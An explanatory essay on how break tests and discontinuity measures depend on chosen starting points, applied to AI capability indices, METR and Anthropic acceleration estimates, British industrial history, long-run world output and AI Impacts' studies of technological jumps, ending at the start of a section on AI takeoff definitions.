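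where y is the measure of progress, t is time and τ is the break date. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If τ is known, least squares gives the other three numbers directly. If it isn't, a computer sets τ to one candidate date, fits the line, records the squared error and moves on to the next date. The estimated break date is the one with the smallest error.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit is evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The usual test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, assumes that the analyst chose the date in advance, for instance because a law took effect that day. When a single coefficient may change, the analyst reports a break if the test statistic exceeds about 3.84, which happens 5 percent of the time in data with no break.

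An analyst who tries every date and uses the largest test statistic will often get a large value by chance. If a series has a constant average and the analyst searches the middle 70 percent of its dates for a change in that average, the largest statistic will exceed 3.84 about a third of the time.

In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how the largest statistic behaves when there is no break. In this example, the threshold has to rise from 3.84 to about 8.7 to bring false alarms back to 5 percent. It has to rise further if more coefficients can change or if the search covers more of the series. The search has to leave out dates near either end, where two or three observations can produce almost any slope. Andrews's tables assume data without a trend, so series that grow over time, as AI scores do, need different thresholds.

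In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best single break, tests whether adding a second improves the fit by more than searching for another date would by chance, and continues until no additional break passes the test. They also derived confidence intervals for the dates. If AI progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2025, a model with one break could not show both changes.

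### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

A search for a break needs a measure that covers several years, and most benchmarks become too easy before then. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining nearly 40 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It uses the method described earlier for putting benchmarks on one scale, but also estimates how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with ability:

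expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − D))

where α is the steepness and, as before, θ is the model's ability and D the benchmark's difficulty. The formula leaves the units open, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a break in this index between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 had the highest score so far when they came out. Epoch fitted lines with one bend to those 17 scores, trying 5,000 break dates and leaving out the first and last tenth. The line that fit best bends on 8 April 2024. It rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

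Epoch checked the result in two ways. It compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line did better on both. It also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, allowing repeats. The bent line did better in 90 percent of the samples on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC. A similar exercise on the full set of models gave a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up. The interval for the break date ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, a span of 17 months.

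These checks are weaker than a test like Andrews's, but Epoch published the scores, so anyone can estimate how much searching for the best date affects the result. The bent line's squared error is 42 percent smaller than the straight line's. If somebody had chosen 8 April 2024 as the break date in advance, an improvement that large in 17 points would occur by chance about 0.7 percent of the time. Allowing for the search raises this to roughly 4 percent. That is still fair evidence of a break, but the calculation assumes that the 17 errors are independent. They are not, because each record score has to beat the one before.

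The date of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Moving the bend in the fitted line by three months changes the fitted scores by at most 1.8 points, which is less than the typical error of 2.9 points around the line. Observations near the bend provide little information about its exact date because the lines for the earlier and later trends are still close together there.

### How the first model changes the size of the speed-up

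Only six of the 17 record scores come before the break, and four of those fall between December 2021 and March 2022. Epoch warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, but says that excluding those models doesn't substantially change its conclusions. The table shows the results of refitting the bent line to Epoch's published scores with other choices.

| First model in the series | Break date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
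|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 times |
| Gopher (December 2021) | 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 1.85 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8 April 2024 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6 times |

Progress still speeds up if the series starts with GPT-4, but by a factor of six instead of about two. GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models when it came out, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, did so almost a year later by less than one point. A series that starts with GPT-4 therefore shows almost no progress in its first year.

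Removing GPT-4 has the opposite effect. In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4, which Epoch judged to be the first true frontier model in its standard data. If the line starts with the next model, Claude 3 Opus, the non-reasoning rate rises to about 11 points a year, and the ratio of the reasoning rate to the non-reasoning rate falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

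GPT-4 therefore accounts for much of the measured difference between the two kinds of model. Leaving it out isn't obviously right either, because the remaining non-reasoning models all date from February 2024 or later and may already belong to the faster period.

### Whether reasoning models caused the break

Epoch's best break date is five months before the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024. This is a problem for the obvious explanation of the faster trend, which is the arrival of reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, found the same problem in METR's time horizons. It estimated the break date a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data points. The median was late April 2024, and 95 percent of the dates fell before mid-May. Several models without built-in reasoning were thus already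 on the faster trend.

A reader of the post suggested that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers caused the speedup, and that companies may have used it before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming for a non-reasoning model, and some people suspected at the time that it had been trained this way. The post's author considered the idea plausible but didn't know when companies had begun using this training widely.

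The timing may also be less of a problem than it looks. For Epoch's 17 scores, a trend that breaks on the day o1-preview came out explains 96.0 percent of the variation, compared with 96.5 percent for the best-fitting date. In METR's series, Epoch found a break in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40 percent. These break dates are too imprecise to rule out or confirm a cause that arrived five months after the best-fitting date.

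Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, measured how well each curve predicted later models' results, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to match past noise does badly on this test. The paper applied it to the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools.

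Progress sped up on the first three measures. Two separate lines predicted these best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

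A search for a break date will return one even if progress accelerated smoothly and there was no break. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, acknowledges that its analysis looks for a single break, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* also objects to the index's scale, comparing it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If each point above about 129 counted for only 0.54 of a point, the models would keep the same ranking and the bend in Epoch's fitted line would disappear. The essay adds that people design benchmarks around the models they have, so the 2024 breaks in the index and in METR's series may share a measurement error. Both measures rely on checkable tasks, so they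 do not confirm each other as strongly as two unrelated measures would.

### How AI companies compare slopes

AI companies now use break tests to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch's index. This version includes internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public one. Anthropic fitted a bent line to the scores of its own best models, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn rather than searching for the best date. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

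*Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break later hardly changes the slope before it, which is fitted to several years of models, but more than doubles the slope after it, because the same rise is spread over two months instead of more than four. The steeper slope then depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, which gained about 11 points. If its score were three points too high, the corrected slope would be 18 points a year lower. An error of this size is possible, since Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model precisely.

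Anthropic's best safeguard was to repeat the whole calculation at each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Andrews's thresholds guard against the same danger. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, with large error bars, and did not know whether the faster pace would last. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's public index.

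Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped much. It could publish few details, so readers can't check this.

By November, with more models to measure, the evidence of acceleration looked stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards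 Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

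In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a third reading, that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, the overall frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI was overtaking everyone else. Anthropic's speedup might then be the same gain from training in reasoning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. Epoch's public scores fit this reading. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026.

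METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for around 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. The break date can't confirm or refute the estimate, because better AI assistants and a late start in reasoning training would both make progress speed up in late 2025. The date does show that a break in "the frontier" can reflect a change in which company leads, so a slope comparison should follow the same group of developers before and after the break.

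### Rostow's take-off

Economic historians had a similar argument in the mid-twentieth century. The American economist Walt Rostow proposed in a 1956 article and in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) that each industrial economy had gone through a "take-off" of two or three decades, after which growth sustained itself. He dated Britain's to 1783–1802, the United States' to 1843–60 and Japan's to 1878–1900.

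The theory's central claim was measurable. During take-off, a country's productive investment was supposed to rise from 5 percent of national income or less to more than 10 percent. One or more manufacturing industries would also grow rapidly, and political and social institutions would adapt to keep growth going.

Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop national income statistics, objected at a 1960 conference that the data did not show Rostow's take-off stage. Where figures existed, he found no doubling of the investment share during the decades Rostow proposed, and no matching jump in the growth of national product. He also complained that Rostow had not described the take-off precisely enough to separate it from the stage before, when an economy builds up the conditions for growth, or the stage after, when growth continues. An analyst therefore could not tell from the data alone when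 the take-off began.

This objection is stronger than saying Rostow's date was off by ten years. If the growth rate rises slowly over a century, any start date within that century is just one point in a gradual rise, and there are no decisive decades for a theory to explain. Rostow could still reply that national totals hide a sudden change in a few leading industries, such as cotton, which were too small at first to affect the totals.

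### Break tests on British industry

Later work on Britain showed how far the supposed break depended on the figures used. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British national output grew by about 2 percent a year between 1780 and 1801, three times as fast as in the previous two decades. In 1985, Nicholas Crafts put growth in 1780–1801 at about 1.3 percent, less than twice the earlier rate. Much of the revision came from how industries were weighted. Cotton output grew very fast, so an index that gives cotton too large a share of early industry makes the whole economy seem to speed up earlier and more sharply than it did. Knick Harley had found the same problem in older indices of industrial production.

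The statistical method also mattered. In 1989, Crafts, Stephen Leybourne and Terence Mills analysed British industrial production from 1700 to 1913 with a model in which the trend growth rate can change a little every year. They found that the growth rate had risen gradually, with no single date at which industry took off. In the 1990s, David Greasley and Les Oxley instead tested how the series responds to shocks and when that response changes. They concluded that the series behaved differently from 1780 to 1851 than it did before or after.

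Part of this disagreement comes from what each method can find. A model that lets the growth rate drift tends to show a sharp break as a quick but smooth rise, while a model with fixed breaks divides a smooth rise into periods. Epoch's comparison of eight curves is a better design because it tests both sudden and gradual accelerations on the same data. But specialists still disagree about whether British industrial growth had a break, even with more than two centuries of annual figures, and Epoch's first analysis has only 17 scores covering four years.

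### World output over thousands of years

The same question arises over the longest period for which anyone has estimated economic growth. World output has clearly grown much faster in the past two centuries than in the previous ten thousand years, but it could have followed either one continuously accelerating curve or a few long phases of steady growth with rapid changes between them.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson favoured a model in which economic growth happens in distinct phases. He fitted two million years of estimated world output with a combination of three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. On this model, the growth rate stays steady until a new phase begins, and the past rate is little help in predicting when that will happen.

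David Roodman fitted a single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without random variation, its basic form is

dY/dt = sY^(1 + B)

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth at rate s. If B is positive, the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's version adds random shocks, so that one lucky century can raise growth for a long time afterwards. Fitted to the full series, it put the median date of infinite output at 2047. Roodman did not take this as a literal forecast, since resources are finite, but as a sign that steady growth is not the historical norm.

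The two models disagree most about the farming era. If a single curve describes history, the growth rate should have risen throughout those millennia, but if farming was one phase, it should have stayed roughly constant. The figures for that period are also among the least reliable, because researchers usually estimate ancient output by multiplying a guess at the population by an assumed income per person.

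Small errors in those guesses change the shape of the curve. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put world output, in 1990 prices, at about $105 billion in the year 1 and $120 billion in the year 1000, which is growth of 0.013 percent a year. If the true figure for the year 1 was 15 percent higher, output didn't grow at all in that millennium. If Maddison's figure for the year 1 was 15 percent too high, the growth rate doubles. His estimates show growth of about 0.15 percent a year over the next 500 years, which is eleven times his rate for the first millennium but only about five times the doubled rate.

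Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data are too poor to support a single accelerating curve. He thought that a few distinct transitions, each with its own causes, were at least as plausible. Good data clearly show only one acceleration, the Industrial Revolution, which fits both accounts. A researcher who starts the series in 1500 avoids the least reliable estimates but also loses most of the farming era, and with it the evidence that could distinguish the two accounts.

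## Measuring sudden jumps against past trends

A break test looks for a change in a trend's slope, but a single invention can also lift a measure far above its trend in one step. AI Impacts, the group that estimated how long AI took to cross the human range, wanted to know how likely AI is to make such a jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collects examples of these jumps, which it calls discontinuities, from the history of technology. It measures each one in years, by subtracting the time that actually passed from the time the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress. The size of a jump therefore depends on the starting point chosen for the earlier trend.

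### Turning progress into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. Researchers choose a metric, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, and look up its record values over time. For each new record, they decide where the relevant past trend begins and whether it is linear or exponential. They then take the average rate of progress between that trend's first and last points. For a linear trend, the size of the discontinuity is

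D = (y₂ − y₁)/r − (t₂ − t₁), where r = (y₁ − y₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

Here y₀ is the value at the start of the trend, y₁ is the last record before the new one, y₂ is the new record, and t₀, t₁ and t₂ are their dates. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

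The table shows how this example changes if the past trend starts later. It uses an invented history in which the measure was 400 units in 1800, 500 in 1890, 560 in 1898, 600 in 1900 and 800 in 1905.

| Past trend begins | Past rate (units a year) | Discontinuity, linear trend (years) | Discontinuity, exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 2 | 95 | 66 |
| 1890 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 1898 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

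AI Impacts reports jumps of more than ten years of progress at the past rate, and calls them large if they reach 100 years. The 1905 record falls just short of large if the trend starts in 1800, but isn't a discontinuity if the trend starts in 1898. The cutoff for a discontinuity is a past rate of 13.3 units a year, at which 200 units equal 15 years of progress.

Because only two points set the past rate, an error in the first one can greatly change the estimated discontinuity. If the true value in 1890 was 550 instead of 500, the linear discontinuity measured from that year rises from 15 years to 35.

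Subtracting the elapsed time keeps delayed progress from counting as a jump. If a measure does not change for a century and then advances by a century's worth of progress at once, its discontinuity is zero.

### Judging which past is relevant

Researchers at AI Impacts choose the start of the trend by judgement, not by a formula, and reconsider it at each new record. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a record set in 1992 only with progress since 1967.

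When progress seems to have sped up, they generally start a new trend at the third record of the faster phase. They still compare the second record with the old, slower rate because the first could be a fluke. This precaution is sensible, but it means a lasting acceleration can appear in the results as two jumps followed by none, even if later records rise just as quickly.

The Egyptian pyramids show why sudden jumps can be hard to measure against past trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the tallest human structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres. Then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, and four more record-breaking pyramids raised the height to 146.5 metres within about a century. Djoser and the next pyramid, at Meidum, both count as jumps of more than 1,000 years of progress at the past rate. But there was no clear trend after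 Djoser, so the number for Meidum means little.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the new record clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data are noisy or sparse, a record well above the best-guess trend line isn't surprising, so the jump doesn't count as robust.

Missing early records can also create an apparent jump. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. Two obscure improvements, in 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but AI Impacts suspects that they only reflect ignorance of earlier gins. This is another example of left truncation. If gradual improvements went unrecorded, the estimated past rate is too low and the first well-documented machine looks revolutionary.

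### Land speed records

The land speed record rose from 39 mph in 1898 to more than 760 mph in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the past rate when it fits one straight line to the whole history. When it fits separate lines to different periods, it finds four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The record speeds show where the difference comes from. Lines that begin in August 1939 and November 1965 reproduce all four figures. The table compares these figures with what the same formula gives for a single line that begins in December 1898.

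| Date of record | Speed (mph) | Rise on previous record (mph) | Years ahead, one line from 1898 | Years ahead, several lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1964 | 434 | 21 | 3.7 | 12 |
| 13 October 1964 | 469 | 35 | 5.8 | 13 |
| 15 October 1964 | 526 | 58 | 8.8 | Less than 10 |
| 25 September 1997 | 714 | 80 | −2.5 | 25 |
| 15 October 1997 | 762 | 48 | 6.9 | 13 |

The land speed record set in September 1997 came 25 years earlier than the trend since 1965 would predict, but two and a half years later than the trend since 1898 would predict. Records rose by only about 2 mph a year between 1965 and 1983. The trend since 1898 averages about 7 mph a year because it includes the rapid gains of the 1920s and 1930s, as well as the burst of jet-car records in 1964 and 1965.

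The biggest rise of October 1964, 58 mph in two days, isn't among the four discontinuities. It came after two fast records in a row, so under the third-point rule it belongs to a new trend. If it were measured from 1939, as the previous two were, it would be about 14 years ahead of the past trend.

A single line fits this history poorly, so the version with several lines is more informative. But the four jumps are less striking than the change in pace. AI Impacts estimates that progress averaged 1.8 mph a year before the second jet-powered record, in 1964, and 164 mph a year from then through 1965. The first jet-powered record was not a discontinuity. The two rates are better evidence of how jet engines affected land speed than the number of years any one car was ahead of the trend.

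### Ten large jumps, five moderate ones and 48 doubtful cases

Grace reports results for 37 trends, although the project page counts 38. Ten events produced large robust discontinuities in at least one trend, and five more produced moderate robust ones, of ten to 100 years. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of its best-guess trend, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable.

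The choice of starting point hardly changes estimates of the largest jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. Even if explosives had been improving ten times as fast before then, the jump would still be hundreds of years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message, because the fastest alternative was a ship.

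The measured size of smaller jumps depends more on which trend they are compared with. In 1987, a ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised the highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, from around 30 kelvin to over 90. This was a jump of 140 years at the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same rise would have been only about nine years ahead of the trend.

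Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that after a jump there is a good chance of more fast progress. The observation came from a quick look at the data. The third-point rule probably contributes to it, because the first two records of any much faster phase are likely to count as jumps.

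The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much as its start. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long data series for the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships. On a linear or exponential trend, the ship was around 400 years ahead of its time. But warship sizes had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the eleven discontinuities in warship tonnage disappear.

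Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives a third figure for the same ship, about 40 years. This is the time from the *Great Eastern* in 1858 to the first longer ship in 1899. The method doesn't use a past trend, so it doesn't require choosing a starting point for one. But the result also depends on what happened later. If shipowners saw the *Great Eastern* lose money and stopped wanting giant ships, the wait would be long even if the ship had been only slightly ahead of its time.

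Sempere's series starts in the nineteenth century and leaves out the *Thalamegos*, a 115-metre vessel from about 200 BCE. By Sempere's account, no European ship was longer until the *Great Eastern*, at 211 metres. A series of records starting with the *Thalamegos* would show no progress for two thousand years. The past rate would be zero, so AI Impacts' formula would give an infinite discontinuity.

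The size of a jump also depends on the scale used for the trend. For the time needed to travel around the world, Sempere finds that the first record set by plane, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend in days but 40.5 years ahead of the trend in the logarithm of days. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead on the first scale and 27.5 years ahead on the second. The logarithm is the better choice here because the straight line in days would soon have predicted negative travel times.

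Researchers also have to decide what belongs in the series. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner and 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they lacked the range to cross, so their earlier progress wasn't in the data. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have flown the Atlantic at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone who followed aircraft instead of crossings could have anticipated the jump.

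### How the cases were chosen

AI Impacts looked for examples likely to show jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching for images of abrupt graphs, but left about fifty unexamined or unfinished. It favoured metrics whose data were easy to find. AI Impacts therefore treats its main result, that 32 percent of trends had at least one large robust discontinuity, as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It may also have missed jumps in some trends because it studied only part of their history.

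Grace calls much of the data somewhat unreliable and expects further work to change many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten large robust events gained or lost more than three entries. That confidence seems reasonable for jumps of thousands of years, but less so for the 48 doubtful events, because another researcher might have started many of those trends at a different point.

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24 percent of the sample, were big. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust discontinuities, which gives a rate of about 8 percent, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

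Although the sample is better, the measurement is worse because Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia entries. Sempere also suspected that an interest in discontinuities had produced some false positives. AI Impacts' investigation included eight of the same technologies. Sempere had listed seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

Sempere also thinks the robust class leaves out real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. AI Impacts agrees that prices dropped steeply, but considers the earlier trend too ambiguous to say how far ahead of it the drop was. Both positions are defensible, since a jump may have happened even if there is no clear trend for measuring its size in years.

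The estimated frequency of jumps also depends on the starting point. Sempere counted the years from the first mention of each technology to its first big discontinuity and got an average of 1,055, or about a 0.1 percent chance per year. Leaving out printing, and counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later, reduced the average to 88 years and raised the chance to about 1 percent per year. AI Impacts reports 0.1 percent per year when it averages the rates of individual trends, but 0.02 percent when it pools all the years, because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any data.

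For a forecast about AI, the rate since 1750 is more relevant, because technology changed slowly for most of the earlier period. Discontinuities can also be measured without counting years. Large robust discontinuities made up 1.4 percent of new data points and 14 percent of total progress in an average trend. Adding centuries with no new data points to the start of a series would not change either figure.

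### Why ten years is a long time in AI

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no discontinuity in either. Ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and helped start the deep learning era, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition. That trend covered only two years of contest results, so it is weak evidence about how AlexNet compared with earlier decades of work.

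The ten-year criterion is also much harder to meet when progress is fast. If a capability doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or an increase of roughly 145,000 times. If it doubles every four months, ten years is 30 doublings, or an increase of roughly a billion times. At either rate, a model a hundred times as capable as its predecessor would fall well short of the criterion.

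A comment on Sempere's post applies this to spending, using a hypothetical secret government project that had spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest other projects cost about $100 million. OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase is slightly under four years of progress. At the later estimate of 6 to 7.6 months per doubling, it is 6.6 to 8.4 years. The project would not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' criterion at either rate. Recent studies of AI therefore measure jumps in months.

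### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend since early 2025

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people disagreed about how exceptional its hacking ability was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit software flaws, into a version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

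These figures are for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. An earlier internal version was about as capable as GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks this explains part of the disagreement, since some people had seen results only for the earlier version. The result also covers only exploiting flaws. No benchmark for discovering them was hard enough to show a trend.

Epoch AI gives no figure for a trend that starts before 2025, but a simple example shows how an earlier start could change the result. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for 15 months, and a new model scores 8.2 points above the recent line. The model is seven months ahead of a line that starts when the pace changed. A least-squares line through all the data rises by only 10 points a year and ends well below the latest scores, so the model is 13 months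 ahead of that line. AI Impacts' method, which uses the average rate between the first and last points, gives a lead of nine to ten months.

The slopes of Epoch's general index can't provide a real estimate to replace this example. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts each specialised index on the same scale as the general one, so the numbers don't show whether cybersecurity skills have improved at the same rate as AI overall.

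Studies of time horizons in cybersecurity report trends with different starting points. According to Import AI (2026), the safety group Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months for leading models since 2019, but 5.7 months for those since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured time horizons at 80 percent success. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a November 2025 estimate of 8 months for the doubling time, and a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months based on models since late 2024.

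The table applies these rates to a hypothetical model released two months after the previous record holder, with a time horizon four times as long. At the trend rate, a fourfold increase takes two doubling times, so the model is ahead of the trend by two doubling times minus two months.

| Past trend | Doubling time (months) | Lead of the imaginary model (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
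| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 | 14 |
| AISI, since late 2024 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

In both studies, the slower trend roughly doubles the lead. Leaving out any single model has a smaller effect. It changes AISI's figure of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would give a lead of 6.2 to 8 months.

AISI reports that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded both the November and the February trends, but can't say by exactly how much. The model completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests put no firm upper limit on its horizon. AISI didn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. AI Impacts' third-point rule is meant to handle this uncertainty.

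*Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* notes that Mythos Preview was on trend by another measure, METR's 50 percent time horizon, although its score was above the range that METR considers reliable. METR's tasks cover software work more broadly, so a model could be on trend there and still be ahead of trend in cybersecurity.

The trend used to judge a new model should also exclude that model, because including it makes the trend steeper and the jump look smaller. For METR's 80 percent horizons since late 2024, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The difference is small, but it would be larger in a series with fewer models.

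It is easier to measure how far behind a model is than how far ahead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. To measure that gap, Barry could look up when closed models had the same score. To say that Mythos Preview was seven months early, Epoch had to estimate when a model like it would otherwise have arrived, which requires a trend with a starting point.

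A lead in months also doesn't show how much difference a model makes in practice. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph is compatible with a huge jump in practical impact. A reader of Sempere's post goes further and calls the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for thinking about AI risk. The reader argues that nearly anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and measures, and that a better test is whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, ships may have improved steadily in Europe, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs.

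This objection is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth graph. But governments and companies that want to prepare for the next model still need to estimate when it will come, which requires knowing whether the latest one was early or the pace of progress has changed.

The same problem recurred in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the general Capabilities Index, above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. If Astra was the first model of a faster phase, AI Impacts' rule would also compare Fable 5.2 with the older trend. The third model of that phase would start a new trend, and an equally large gain might then not count as a jump.

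## How long an AI takeoff lasts under different starting points

Forecasters who disagree about how long an AI takeoff will last are often using different starting points, different end points or both.

### Four definitions of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known classification of takeoff speeds in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines takeoff as the period between machines reaching roughly human-level intelligence and reaching superintelligence. A takeoff is slow if it lasts "decades or centuries", moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts "minutes, hours, or days". The time machines take to reach human level doesn't affect which category a takeoff falls into.

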